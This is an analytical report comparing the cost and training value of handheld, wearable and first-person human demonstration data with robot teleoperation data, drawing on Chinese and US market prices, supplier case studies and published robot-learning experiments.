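The cost of an accepted hour depends on how many hours of the shift the collector spends recording, and that number is assumed here. If the collector records for four hours and 85% of the data is accepted, the shift produces 3.4 accepted hours at 92 yuan ($14) each. Recording for three hours raises the cost to 123 yuan ($18), and recording for six lowers it to 62 yuan ($9). An accepted hour from the two-person teleoperation station costs 485 yuan ($72) at 2.5 hours a shift, about five times the four-hour estimate.

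The handheld estimate leaves out management, travel between locations and the computing needed for tracking. Those costs, plus the seller's margin, could explain why the estimate is slightly below the market range of 100 to 300 yuan that 易 reports for data recorded without a robot.

### A test of handheld data alone

Developers have mostly used handheld data for pretraining and kept teleoperation for post-training. Wei and colleagues, who work at the company Simple AI, tested whether accurate handheld data could replace teleoperation in post-training as well. They chose four tasks for a two-armed robot:

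- wiping a stain with a towel
- folding a shirt
- putting a remote control into a storage box
- sorting a fruit and a vegetable onto different plates

For each task, they recorded 3,200 handheld demonstrations, lasting 10 to 20 hours in total, and about 300 teleoperated ones, lasting 3 to 7 hours. They trained three robot models on each kind of data and ran 40 trials per task with each trained version, 960 in all. The bottom row of the table shows their combined results.

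| Model | Success with handheld data | Success with teleoperation data |
|---|---:|---:|
| StarVLA-QwenPI | 51.3% (82 of 160) | 53.8% (86 of 160) |
| OpenPI-π0.5 | 77.5% (124 of 160) | 74.4% (119 of 160) |
| LingBot-VA | 56.9% (91 of 160) | 57.5% (92 of 160) |
| All three | 61.9% (297 of 480) | 61.9% (297 of 480) |

The totals are identical, but with this many trials the true difference could still be about six percentage points either way. The first model's result is especially informative because the model had no earlier training on robot actions. The other two had already been pretrained by their developers, so their results don't show that a robot can be trained without any robot data.

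The teleoperation data came from the room where the trials took place and the handheld data did not, which favoured teleoperation. But the handheld data also had an advantage, because the robot carried the same gripper and wrist cameras as the handheld device, so only the arms differed. Handheld data is likely to be a worse match for a robot with a different gripper.

On the remote-control task, it took between 1,600 and 3,200 handheld demonstrations to match about 300 teleoperated ones, or roughly five to eleven for each teleoperated demonstration. The π0.5 model succeeded in 77.5% of trials with the teleoperated data. With handheld data, it succeeded in 37.5% of trials with 400 demonstrations, 65% with 800, 70% with 1,600 and 85% with 3,200. With 6,400 it reached 82.5%, so extra data had stopped helping.

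The transfer rate is better per hour than per demonstration because handheld demonstrations are much shorter. Across the four tasks, 10 to 20 handheld hours were as useful as 3 to 7 teleoperated hours, a transfer rate of 0.3 to 0.35. The rate could be higher, because the remote-control results suggest that fewer handheld hours might have been enough. It could also be lower, because Wei and colleagues did not test whether fewer than 300 teleoperated demonstrations would have worked as well.

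At the rates estimated above, the handheld data for one task would cost about 920 to 1,850 yuan ($137 to $275), compared with 1,450 to 3,400 yuan ($217 to $506) for the teleoperation data. The saving is only around 40%, even though an hour of handheld data costs a fifth as much as an hour of teleoperation data. The handheld data would take one person three to six working days, and the teleoperation data would take a similar number of person-days split between two people, so the saving comes from lower pay and from not needing a robot or a site.

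A model trained on handheld data may also learn less about recovering from mistakes. LingBot-VA moved more smoothly after training on handheld data than after training on teleoperation data, but it sometimes needed several attempts to grasp the remote control. It succeeded on that task in 42.5% of trials, compared with 50% after teleoperation training, a difference of only three trials that could be due to chance. Wei and colleagues deliberately record some failures and recoveries to fill this gap.

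Pretraining on 4,000 hours of the same kind of data further raised StarVLA-QwenPI's success rate across the four tasks by 18.1 percentage points, to about 69%, with the same post-training data. On the remote-control task, the pretrained model did better with 800 demonstrations than the version without pretraining did with 3,200.

Wei and colleagues have collected more than 20,000 hours of this data and released 2,000 of them for free, under a licence that allows commercial use. The released hours contain over 482,000 demonstrations from more than 110 locations. At market prices, 2,000 hours would cost 200,000 to 600,000 yuan ($30,000 to $89,000).

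### Mixing in a little robot data

Wang and colleagues, at the robotics company X Square Robot, compared a model trained on 500 teleoperated demonstrations with one trained on 500 handheld demonstrations and only 50 teleoperated ones. On five tasks, the second model matched the first or came close. Both folded a towel in 87.5% of trials and picked up bananas in 75%.

This mix is about seven times cheaper than 500 teleoperated demonstrations, not twenty times, the figure the paper's abstract gives. A factor of twenty is impossible because the mix includes 50 teleoperated demonstrations, which alone cost a tenth as much as 500. The paper explains its figure by saying that handheld data costs about a twentieth as much as teleoperation data. At that price, the 500 handheld demonstrations cost as much as 25 teleoperated ones. Adding the other 50 brings the total to the equivalent of 75 teleoperated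 demonstrations, or 15% of the original cost.

Wang and colleagues say their one-twentieth figure accounts for equipment maintenance, platform development and the limits on what operators can do, but they give no amounts. As a rough check, the estimates above put the cost of a handheld hour at about a fifth of that of a teleoperated hour, and Wang and colleagues' collectors finish tasks 1.7 to 2.3 times as fast with handheld grippers. A teleoperated demonstration would therefore cost nine to twelve times as much as a handheld one, well short of twenty times. If a handheld demonstration costs a tenth as much as a teleoperated one, the mix would cost 20% as much as teleoperation alone.

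A twentieth would be realistic if the teleoperation station produced only about 1.3 accepted hours a shift. Some stations may have been that slow. 张 (2026), in *时薪45元，“数据零工”来了！数据采集正在走向全民众包* ("45 yuan an hour: data gig workers are here"), quotes an executive at the retailer JD.com who said that eight hours of teleoperation had produced one hour of valid data a year earlier.

Without a breakdown, it is also unclear whether the one-twentieth figure covers rejected recordings, labelling, computing or the robot time that Wang and colleagues use to play back samples of their data. A small team that buys a robot to record 50 demonstrations spends much more on the robot per demonstration than a busy centre does, although the team would need a robot for testing anyway.

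The experiment leaves some doubt about how much the handheld data contributed. Wang and colleagues did not compare the model trained on the mix with one trained on the 50 teleoperated demonstrations alone, or show that the original model needed all 500. If 200 would have been enough for the towel task, the handheld data replaced far fewer teleoperated demonstrations than it appears to. The 50 robot demonstrations may not always be necessary, since in a similar banana task, a model trained on 500 handheld demonstrations alone succeeded 75% of the time.

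A test by Wang and colleagues provides stronger evidence that the handheld data helps. They kept all 500 teleoperated demonstrations and added 500 handheld ones, and success at putting a flower in a vase rose from 50% to 75%.

At face value, about one handheld demonstration replaced each teleoperated one here, compared with five to eleven in Wei and colleagues' remote-control test. The small amount of robot data may explain part of the difference, since human data often becomes more useful once a model has some robot data, but the tasks, models and devices also differed. If robot data does have this effect, removing the last 50 robot demonstrations could cost more than keeping them.

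### GEN-1 and half a million hours from wearable devices

The largest reported use of this kind of data is in pretraining. *GEN-1*, published by the robotics company Generalist in April 2026 about its latest model, describes a base model trained without any robot data. The training set contains more than half a million hours of data from people wearing low-cost devices. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes these devices as wearable pincers that record small movements and images, so they capture both the action and the view, as UMI grippers do.

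For each new task, Generalist then adds about an hour of robot data, from which the model must learn both the task and the robot's body. The company reports an average success rate of 99%, compared with 64% for its previous model, GEN-0, and 19% for a version of GEN-0 without pretraining. These averages match the results for three tasks: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. Generalist says other tasks have not reached 99%.

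The rise from 19% to 64% is the best evidence for the value of the wearable data, because it comes from comparing the same model with and without pretraining. The further rise to 99% with GEN-1 came from more data, more computing, better training methods, human guidance and reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves through practice. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* gives separate evidence that the amount of data matters. More pretraining data reduced prediction errors on all 16 sets of tasks and raised success on real robots after post-training on 5.6 hours of task data.

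Generalist doesn't give the cost of its recordings. At Chinese market prices for data recorded without a robot, half a million hours would cost 50 to 150 million yuan ($7.5 to $22 million). The same number of teleoperated hours would cost 250 to 500 million yuan ($37 to $75 million).

Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. A centre with 100 robots, each producing 2.5 accepted hours a shift, would need more than seven years to record half a million hours. A thousand people with handheld grippers, each producing 3.4 accepted hours a day, would need about seven months. Generalist says it has shipped thousands of its devices. In China, the head of Mifeng, a data company spun out of AgiBot, told 张 that individual customers now ask for 10,000 sets of capture equipment. He still considers robot data indispensable for the later stages of training. Mifeng's own teleoperation site runs two full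 shifts a day.

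## What people are paid to film their work, and what the footage costs to prepare

First-person video needs even less equipment than handheld capture, and a sewing worker or a parent doing housework can record it without changing what they do. Pay for filming is therefore low, and most of the cost can come later, when a supplier turns the video into data a model can learn from.

### What wearers earn in China

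The cheapest footage comes from people who are already at work. 易 describes a garment factory that gave its sewing workers head-mounted cameras and paid them an extra 10 yuan ($1.49) for each hour they wore them. They sewed as usual, and soon almost everyone in the factory was wearing a camera. The factory still needs the clothes and pays the normal wage for making them, so filming adds only 10 yuan an hour to its labor costs. Many of the workers did not mind where the videos went. If they did, the factory would probably have to pay more.

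Rest of World reports that Gao Bo, a stay-at-home mother in her fifties, earns 20 yuan ($3) an hour for filming her chores six hours a day.

Mifeng, AgiBot's data spin-off, pays the same base rate on its crowdsourcing platform, 20 yuan per accepted hour. It adds a bonus of 0, 20, 23 or 25 yuan an hour, depending on how many accepted hours the collector records that day. When Mifeng presented the platform in August, a demonstrator told 张 that collectors would earn 45 yuan ($6.71) an hour, but 易 tried it in October and found that 45 yuan is the top rate.

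Collectors also have to rent the camera for at least a week. One model costs about 39 yuan a day, though it cost 19 yuan during a promotion. 易 recorded about half an hour of chores such as wiping tables. Mifeng accepted between 20 and 30 minutes of the footage, and 易 earned less than 10 yuan. If Mifeng accepted 24 minutes, a yield of 80%, 易 would have earned 8 yuan, which is 11 yuan less than a day's rent at the promotional rate.

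Longer recording days spread the rent over more footage. The table shows what a collector keeps for each recorded hour, assuming the same 80% yield and a camera in use every day.

| Hours recorded per day | 20 yuan rate, 19 yuan rent | 20 yuan rate, 39 yuan rent | 45 yuan rate, 39 yuan rent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 6.5 yuan | −3.5 yuan | 16.5 yuan |
| 4 | 11.3 yuan | 6.3 yuan | 26.3 yuan |
| 6 | 12.8 yuan | 9.5 yuan | 29.5 yuan |

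Two recorded hours may not be enough to earn the top bonus, so the first figure in the last column could be unattainable. At the base rate, someone who films for six hours a day keeps 10 to 13 yuan an hour. The garment worker gets about the same on top of a wage and, as far as 易 reports, pays no rent.

Occasional filming loses money on these terms. A person who records for four hours on two days of the week earns 128 yuan at the base rate and owes 133 yuan in rent, even at the promotional price. Renting out cameras protects Mifeng from the cost of idle equipment, but it also limits the pool of contributors to people who can film for much of the week.

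### Pay in the United States

American rates are about four times as high. *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026) reports $13 to $25 an hour for jobs on the staffing app Instawork, and up to $50 for some recordings. One person earned $80 for two hours of footage. Instawork supplies the equipment but does not pay for rejected recordings. If 80% of the footage is accepted, the usual range falls to about $10 to $20 per recorded hour.

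Some of these jobs require collectors to wear five cameras, spread over the head, chest and both wrists. These collectors also have to keep their hands in view, keep the lighting steady and avoid reflective surfaces.

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, advertises a full-time, six-month job in Los Angeles as a *Helix Data Creator* at $30 an hour. The employee wears the company's sensors to guide robots through human-like motions, which sounds closer to teleoperation than to filming at home. The pay is within the range Robotics Center gives for American teleoperators.

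### Staged tasks

A supplier that stages tasks has to pay workers even when they aren't recording. 钛媒体's *我每天做8小时家务，给机器人当燃料* ("I do eight hours of housework a day as fuel for robots") describes a reporter's trial at such a site in June 2026. In a guest flat in Beijing, pairs of workers made beds, folded towels and tidied tables. One worker in each pair wore a helmet camera, sensor gloves and position trackers, worth about 100,000 yuan ($15,000) in total, while the other ran the software.

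The workers earned 200 yuan ($30) for an eight-hour day shift and 250 yuan for a night shift. The data company said it paid the labour agency 300 yuan per person. Beginners usually produced two to three accepted hours a shift, and experienced workers four to five. Equipment faults took up nearly half of the reporter's shift. Removing and recalibrating the gear took at least 15 minutes, so a pair lost almost half an hour to one toilet break.

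If those hours refer to a pair sharing one set of equipment, labour costs the company 600 yuan a shift, or 120 to 300 yuan ($18 to $45) per accepted hour. Mifeng pays its home collectors 20 to 45 yuan for an accepted hour. The garment factory's rate would be only 20 yuan per usable hour even if half the footage were unusable.

For the extra money, the supplier gets measured finger movements and control over what happens in the recording. The Beijing team leader told workers to vary where the towels lay and how they picked up the pillows. But workers had to move slowly, because quick hands blurred in the video and the sensors lost track of them. They were also not allowed to shake out a duvet, because nothing measured their forearms. A robot trained on these recordings could end up slow too. Robot makers complained to Yicai Global that purpose-built collection sites lack the complexity of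 real workplaces.

Footage of real work shows tasks done at natural speed, but the buyer has less control over what it contains. Zhongyu Li, a roboticist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told 易 that repeating the same video until it fills 100,000 hours adds little useful information. Footage from a sewing line is less repetitive than that, but its hundredth hour is probably worth much less than its first, though each costs 10 yuan in extra pay.

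### Turning footage into training data

A robot model needs much more detail than a person does to understand a video of someone opening a bottle. Someone or something has to work out which hand holds the bottle, which hand turns the cap, in which frames the turn begins and ends, and what path the wrist takes through space. This explanation comes from 凤凰网's *全球最大，谷歌Figure排队买！这个团队，撑起硅谷最火机器人* (2026) ("The world's largest, with Google and Figure queueing to buy: the team behind Silicon Valley's hottest robots"), which promotes the data supplier Maxinsights.

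Before any of that, the supplier has to deal with faces and private details. One cheap method is to leave the job to the wearer. *AoE* (Yang, 2026) describes a phone filming app whose users cut out sensitive or irrelevant frames and approve each clip before uploading it. At the Beijing site, a face in the picture made a recording invalid and the pair had to start again, so privacy lowered the yield instead of adding an editing cost. Protecting privacy is harder in busy workplaces, where, as Shao (2026) points out in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, a worn camera can also record co-workers and passers-by.

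The next job is to cut long recordings into separate actions and describe them. Memories.ai, a San Francisco start-up that Shao profiles, uses AI models to write captions and label actions. It links each description to a moment in the video, so a developer can search for an action without watching hours of footage. But a manager at Nvidia, which supplies some of the models, told Shao that human review is essential when hands move subtly, objects are partly hidden or one action runs into the next.

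Recovering the movements is harder than describing them. A head-mounted camera moves with the wearer, so a hand resting on a table seems to move whenever the wearer looks around. Software has to estimate the camera's path and separate it from the hands' motion. It also has to track the wrists and fingers when the hands cross, a bottle covers the fingers or fast movement blurs the picture.

Better cameras can prevent some of these problems. Yuguang Yuan, the founder of Maxinsights, says in 钛媒体's *对话Maxinsights* ("A conversation with Maxinsights") that the company started with small action cameras, but people's heads moved and their hands kept leaving the picture. Maxinsights then built a headset with six cameras and a 270-degree view. A newer version has four cameras, partly to save money.

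Finally, the supplier checks the result. Yuan wants hand tracking to be accurate to within millimetres and rejects footage without a meaningful task, such as someone playing with a phone. Maxinsights grades the rest by how confident it is in the labels and reprocesses footage that scores low. Yuan would not give a rejection rate, partly because footage that fails once can pass later.

Mifeng's chief executive, Yao Maoqing, gave 张 four tests for valid data:

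- the action has a practical purpose
- the frame rate is stable
- the accuracy of the recorded positions can be verified
- the scenes are varied

The last test applies to the whole dataset, so a flawless recording of someone wiping a table can fail if the buyer already has thousands like it.

Much of this preparation is computing. Zheng reports in *Embodied AI Adopts New Training Data Model* that a new way of collecting robot data in China has sharply increased the volume of data and the processing it needs, and so the demand for cloud computing.

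### Preparation costs and market prices

Preparing footage can cost several times as much as filming it. An unnamed industry expert told the publication ChinaTalk that preparation costs 500 to 700 yuan ($75 to $104) an hour, compared with about 100 yuan ($15) for filming, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). Yet 易 found that data recorded without a robot sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour.

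| Amount | Yuan per hour | Dollars per hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pay for filming real work or chores in China | 10–45 | 1.5–7 |
| Capture | about 100 | 15 |
| Market price of data recorded without a robot | 100–300 | 15–45 |
| Preparation | 500–700 | 75–104 |
| Capture and preparation together | 600–800 | 89–119 |

The full cost of capture includes more than the wearer's pay. 易 lists equipment, finding places to film, managing people and transferring data among a supplier's other costs, and an order may pass through several layers of subcontractors before it reaches the person with the camera.

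The preparation costs and market prices probably describe different products, because a supplier would otherwise lose at least 300 yuan on every hour. 易 writes that some buyers want raw footage for large-scale pretraining, while others want exact movement paths and structured data to suit a particular robot. Customers may also specify the lighting, the background and particular movements, according to EconoTimes. The market price of 100 to 300 yuan is probably for raw or lightly labelled footage, and the expert was probably describing footage prepared to one customer's specification, though neither source says so directly.

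Resale could also narrow the gap. Suppose a supplier spends 700 yuan capturing and preparing an hour of footage, then sells it to three customers. It breaks even at about 233 yuan per sale, which is within the market range. But buyers of tailored footage may insist on exclusive rights, which would rule out resale. EconoTimes says suppliers have little bargaining power, so they may struggle to charge enough for exclusivity.

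Automation may have made the expert's estimate too high for the largest suppliers. The retailer JD.com says it has cut its overall processing cost by 60%, according to Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots* (2026). A cut of that size would bring 500 to 700 yuan down to 200 to 280. This is only an illustration, since Gasgoo does not give JD.com's starting cost.

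By the expert's figures, an hour of fully prepared footage costs 600 to 800 yuan before the supplier's margin, about as much as an hour of teleoperation data, which sells for 500 to 1,000 yuan. First-person video is therefore much cheaper per accepted hour only if the buyer can use it with light preparation, can prepare it cheaply in-house, or shares the cost with other buyers.

The cost also depends on when bad footage is rejected. If an hour of footage costs 100 yuan to capture and 600 to prepare, and the supplier rejects a fifth of the recordings before preparing them, each accepted hour costs 725 yuan. If the customer rejects the same share after preparation, each accepted hour costs 875 yuan. Early checks are worth paying for, and Maxinsights now sells software that checks footage as it arrives.

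### Figure, JD.com and Maxinsights

Figure collects footage for its own robots through an app, which it tested for four months and launched as Index in August 2026. Figure's *Introducing Index* says that outside suppliers could not meet its requirements for volume, variety or quality. Users film their own chores or jobs, or hire a gig worker through the platform to do chores in their home while wearing a camera. 智东西's *Figure正式发布Index* (2026) ("Figure officially launches Index") reported that by launch Figure had paid $15 million for more than 16 million videos from 108 countries, or about 94 cents a video.

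These sources give no hourly rate for Index, but the published numbers imply a rough lower limit. At launch, the app was processing 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. That is a plausible average of about seven hours a week for each of its 44,000 weekly users. If uploads had stayed at that rate for the whole four months, Figure would have collected 5.2 million hours and paid $2.90 for each. Uploads probably grew during the test, so the real total was probably smaller and the average pay higher.

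Figure pays partly for variety. Every 1,000 hours in Index contain 373 different tasks and 116 different settings. By October, users had uploaded 37.5 million videos, according to 易. Figure has promised to spend more than $1 billion on data and computing in the year after the launch, though 智东西 doesn't say how much of that is for footage.

JD.com's plan relies more on organised recruitment. The company aims to collect 5 million hours of human video within a year and 10 million within two, from more than 100,000 employees and 500,000 other people. Ten million hours is about 17 hours per person on average. One JD.com site in the city of Suqian can hold nearly 10,000 people at once. If each produced three accepted hours a day on 264 days a year, the site could supply about 7.9 million hours annually.

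The money to prepare footage looks like a tighter limit than the supply of people to film it. At 20 yuan an hour, wearers would earn 200 million yuan ($30 million) for 10 million hours of footage. Preparing all of that footage at 600 yuan an hour would cost 6 billion yuan ($895 million). JD.com will presumably do less preparation on most of it, or do it much more cheaply. Gasgoo also reports that 95% of JD.com's data is valid, but without a definition of "valid", that figure can't be compared with the yield in 易's trial.

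JD.com has started to sell data as well. Its trading platform opened with 2,000 hours of annotated recordings.

Maxinsights, based in Santa Clara, records and prepares footage for other companies. Dina (2026) reports in *Maxinsights* that the company has more than 5,000 contractors in six countries and over 30 customers. It has captured more than 2 million hours, of which 1.5 million are ready for training. That is about 75%, but the rest may include footage still waiting to be prepared, so the true yield could be higher. Maxinsights says that it films real work in homes, restaurants and hotels, and that its rivals stage tasks and ask people to slow their hands. The Beijing trial shows that at least one supplier works that way.

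Yuan told 钛媒体 that Maxinsights' first order, in 2025, was for 200 hours. Revenue was about $1 million that year, and Yuan expects annual recurring revenue of about $250 million in 2026. The company can record up to 450,000 hours a month. If it did so for a year and sold every hour once, $250 million would be $46 (310 yuan) an hour, close to the top of the Chinese price range. If it sold only the 2 million hours captured so far, the same revenue would be $125 (838 yuan) an hour, slightly more than the cost of capture and custom preparation by the expert's figures.

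The actual price per sale could be lower than either figure because Maxinsights may sell the same footage more than once. 凤凰网 reports that the company has delivered 2 million hours and holds 1.5 million high-quality hours, which could mean that it resold some footage or that some of what it delivered was less thoroughly prepared.

Other suppliers are growing quickly too. Memories.ai says its contributors recorded more than a million hours in the first month of testing its platform, and it wants more than 10 million by March 2027. By the end of August, Mifeng had passed one million hours and made 20,000 capture sets. It expected to reach 10 million hours by the end of the year, which would require each of those sets to record nearly four hours every day. 易 expects this growth to lower the price of ordinary household footage, while difficult tasks, rare settings and data with precise movements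 or touch may continue to sell for more.

### Footage already on the web

Video from the web costs nothing to capture, apart from any licence fee. On the expert's figures, capture accounts for only about 100 of the 600 to 800 yuan that a fully prepared hour costs, so avoiding that expense saves 13% to 17%.

Web video may also be harder to prepare. 凤凰网 notes that the internet holds billions of hours of video, but almost none of it shows work from the point of view of the hands. Ordinary action cameras lost sight of the hands even when Maxinsights filmed specifically for robots. Movements are harder to reconstruct from web video because it cuts between shots and nobody recorded the cameras' lenses and positions. Yao told 张 that internet video is a crutch for the industry's present stage.

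An hour of fully prepared web video is cheaper than a newly filmed hour only if the extra work of finding, screening and reconstructing the web video costs less than the 100 yuan a supplier would spend on filming.

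## Human and robot demonstrations of the same task, with labour counted

Cheap footage saves money only if a robot learns enough from it. Several research teams have tested this by recording the same tasks both by teleoperation and with people using their own hands, then training a robot on each set. In the most useful of these experiments, the researchers also counted person-hours, including helpers' time and time spent on setup, failed attempts and resets.

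Two numbers then decide which method needs less labour. The labour ratio is the person-time for one robot demonstration divided by the person-time for one human demonstration. The transfer rate per demonstration is the number of robot demonstrations that one human demonstration replaces. Their product compares the two methods:

training value of a person-hour, relative to teleoperation = labour ratio × transfer rate per demonstration

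Recording human demonstrations saves labour only if they take less labour than the robot demonstrations they replace. If a robot demonstration takes four times as much labour as a human one, each human demonstration has to replace more than a quarter of a robot demonstration.

### How much faster people record with their own hands

The speed gap tends to widen as tasks get harder. *RoboPaint* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) timed trained operators as they recorded 100 successful demonstrations of six tasks with each method.

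| Task | Teleoperation | Own hands | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Picking and placing | 1 h 30 min | 35 min | 2.6 |
| Opening a box | 2 h | 30 min | 4.0 |
| Pushing a block | 2 h | 30 min | 4.0 |
| Bagging fruit | 10 h | 2 h 20 min | 4.3 |
| Clearing a table | 12 h | 2 h 30 min | 4.8 |
| Folding clothes | 16 h | 3 h | 5.3 |

The times are approximate and exclude any helpers' time. Fan and colleagues attribute the wider gap on the last tasks to two-handed coordination and delicate force control, which are hard to manage through a robot. The time saved grows even faster than the ratio, from 55 minutes for picking and placing to 13 hours for folding clothes. The filming was not cheap, however, because the demonstrators wore sensor gloves in a room with 14 cameras.

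In *DUET*, Zhao, Ge and colleagues (2026) taught a humanoid and a wheeled robot to work together, and compared two people steering the robots with two people doing the task themselves. Sweeping rubbish into a bag took 322 seconds per successful robot recording and 40 per successful human one, a ratio of 8.1. Moving boxes takes the robots twice as long as sweeping, but its ratio was only 4.4, so task length alone does not explain the gap. Across four tasks, human recording was 5.4 times as fast on average. They based each time on ten successful recordings, so the ratios for single tasks are rough.

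Walking robots add another delay, because someone has to bring them back to the start. In *EgoLoAF*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded a humanoid carrying a pack of tissues to a cabinet. Teleoperation took 250 minutes, while filming a person took 62.5 minutes for the same amount of footage. Teleoperation also needed a second person, so it took eight times as much labour. When the robot only had to turn and put the tissues in a box, teleoperation took 35 minutes and filming took 30. Teleoperation still took 2.3 times as much labour, almost entirely because of the second person.

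The ratio also depends on the teleoperation equipment. *DexDirect* (2026) compares three ways of recording with a robot arm and hand, using ten participants and five tasks. In equal time, the participants recorded 481 successful demonstrations by guiding the arm by hand, 151 with the TeleDex system and 28 with AnyTeleop. A team that found human recording four times as fast as TeleDex might find it only 1.3 times as fast as guiding the arm by hand.

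These timings don't give a transfer rate, because a quick recording may teach the robot less. Fan and colleagues tested this by training policies on equal numbers of human and robot demonstrations. They used three tasks and three model set-ups, with ten trials for each combination. The robot succeeded in 78 of 90 trials after training on teleoperated data and 53 of 90 after training on human data. With the best set-up, it succeeded in all 30 trials after training on teleoperated data and 24 of 30 after training on human data.

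A human demonstration was therefore worth less than a robot one on average, but measuring how much less would require larger human datasets. Fan and colleagues also did not test policies for clearing a table or folding clothes, the two tasks with the largest time savings. If each human demonstration of folding replaced only a tenth of a robot one, collecting them 5.3 times faster would not save labour.

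### Four human demonstrations for one robot demonstration

*EgoHumanoid-V2* measures both labour and performance on the Unitree G1 humanoid. Demonstrators wore a camera at the neck and virtual-reality motion trackers. Software ran their movements through the robot's controller in simulation and corrected the motion until the robot's hands or feet followed the person's paths. It also drew robot arms over the human ones in the video. The policies trained on human data used no teleoperated demonstrations of the test tasks.

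The team also trained policies on teleoperated demonstrations of closing a laptop and pulling a curtain. One person steered the robot while another reset it and the scene. A robot demonstration took an average of 140.85 person-seconds, 4.2 times the 33.30 for a human demonstration. The next table compares the scores and labour for each dataset.

| Task | Training data | Score | Labour, with 50 robot demonstrations as 100 |
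|---|---|---:|---:|
| Closing a laptop | 50 robot demonstrations | 63.33% | 100 |
| Closing a laptop | 100 human demonstrations | 48.33% | 69 |
| Closing a laptop | 200 human demonstrations | 53.33% | 137 |
| Pulling a curtain | 50 robot demonstrations | 56.67% | 100 |
| Pulling a curtain | 200 human demonstrations | 53.33% | 73 |

On the curtain task, four human demonstrations roughly replaced one robot demonstration, a transfer rate of about 0.25. Human recording still saved 26.63% of the labour because robot demonstrations of this task were unusually slow to record, each taking 5.45 times as much labour as a human one. At the average labour ratio of about four, the saving would be only 5%, since four human demonstrations take 133 person-seconds and the robot demonstration they replace takes 141.

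For the laptop task, a robot demonstration took only 2.92 times as much labour as a human one. The team reports that using 100 human demonstrations instead of 50 robot demonstrations saved 31.41% of the labour, but the robot scored 15 points lower. With 200 human demonstrations, it still scored 10 points lower, and recording them took 37% more labour than the 50 robot demonstrations. Judged by these scores, teleoperation needed less labour to teach this task.

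The scores are imprecise, though. Each comes from 20 trials of three stages, and scoring stops at the first failure. The curtain results differ by two stages out of 60. The team gives no error bars. If trials were spread evenly over the four possible scores, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two policies would be about 23 points, so even the 15-point gap on the laptop task could be due to chance.

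The transfer rate also depended on the software that converted the movements. With 200 human demonstrations per task, the mean score over four tasks was 51.67% with the path corrections and 21.25% without them, although the recording labour was the same. The laptop policy scored zero without the corrections.

### Near parity with equal amounts of footage

Zeng and colleagues used the same model of humanoid, but their human data came much closer to matching teleoperated data. They filmed 150 demonstrations of each of four tasks with an iPhone on the demonstrator's chest and compared them with teleoperated data containing the same number of video frames. On a 100-point scale of task progress, the robot averaged 73.1 with human data and 74.4 with teleoperated data. They tested each policy in batches of 20 trials per task, so the 1.3-point gap means little.

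The labour ratio averaged 4.03 across the four tasks. Taken at face value, this average means that an hour of human footage replaced an hour of teleoperation and kept the full labour saving. But the cabinet task, with a ratio of 8, raised the average a good deal, and the other three tasks averaged 2.7.

The two policies also received different inputs. The one trained on human data received each hand's position relative to the objects, which software estimated from the camera images, while the teleoperation policy did not. Zeng and colleagues also trained a policy on human data without this input and one on teleoperation data with it, which allows a fairer comparison.

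| Training data | Without hand–object positions | With hand–object positions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human | 53.2 | 73.1 |
| Teleoperation | 74.4 | 86.3 |

With the same inputs, human data scored lower than teleoperation data, by 21.2 points without the positions and 13.2 points with them. An hour of human footage was therefore less useful than an hour of teleoperation, but results from a single dataset size don't show how much less.

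At the average labour ratio, the saving would disappear if the robot needed about four times as much human footage to close the gap. This is plausible, because in *EgoHumanoid-V2* an eightfold increase in human demonstrations, from 25 to 200 per task, raised the mean score by only 13 points. The two teams used different tasks and scales, so this result can't be used to estimate how much more footage the robot would need.

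Several differences may explain why human data did better in this experiment than in *EgoHumanoid-V2*:

- Zeng and colleagues matched the amount of footage, while the other team counted demonstrations. People usually finish a task sooner than a teleoperated robot, so equal footage can contain more human demonstrations.
- Their tasks mostly involve grasping light objects and putting them down. Pressing a laptop shut or dragging a curtain requires sustained contact.
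- Their policy chooses positions for the torso and hands and leaves the legs to a separate controller, which also corrects the arms when the body drifts. The policy in *EgoHumanoid-V2* has to produce commands that coordinate the whole body.
- The hand–object positions help the robot make contact in the right place. They added 19.9 points with human data and 11.9 with teleoperated data.

Zeng and colleagues adopted their way of describing hands relative to objects from *HumanEgo* (2026), which reports results even more favourable to human video. With 30 minutes of training data in total, the robot succeeded in 95% of trials when trained only on human video and 65% when trained only on teleoperation. Success was 72.5% when human video made up a quarter of the 30 minutes and 90% when it made up three quarters.

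The researchers explain that the human movements were smoother, covered more positions and had almost no idle time. They advise users of their method not to pay for teleoperation. Their result shows that a minute of human video can be worth more than a minute of teleoperation, but part of the advantage came from poor teleoperated data. A skilled operator with better controls might have narrowed the gap.

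### Human videos turned into robot demonstrations

Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence for a transfer rate because they tested several dataset sizes. Their software turns each human video into a synthetic robot video and estimates the action labels from the synthetic video. They trained 11 policies to pick up four objects and place them in a container, and tested each policy 28 times per object, or 112 times in total.

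The table shows the success rates and, in brackets, the person-hours needed to record the data for all four tasks. The person-hours are calculated from recording rates of 214 filmed or 38 teleoperated demonstrations per person-hour.

| Demonstrations per task | Teleoperation only | Human video only | Half of each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 18.8% (1.05) | 12.5% (0.19) | 17.0% (0.62) |
| 30 | 34.8% (3.16) | 25.0% (0.56) | 35.7% (1.86) |
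| 50 | 47.3% (5.26) | 35.7% (0.93) | 50.0% (3.10) |
| 100 | not tested | 51.8% (1.87) | 71.4% (6.20) |

Linear interpolation between the human-video results suggests that about 20 videos per task would match 10 teleoperated demonstrations, 48 would match 30, and 86 would match 50. Each video therefore replaced 0.5 to 0.62 of a teleoperated demonstration. Since a teleoperated demonstration took 5.6 times as much labour as a video, a person-hour of filming was worth 2.8 to 3.5 person-hours of teleoperation for training. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' estimate that filming costs about a third as much as teleoperation.

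An hour of human video was about as useful as an hour of teleoperation. The video holds 1.75 times as many demonstrations per hour, so its transfer rate per recorded hour, before any checks, is about 0.9 to 1.1.

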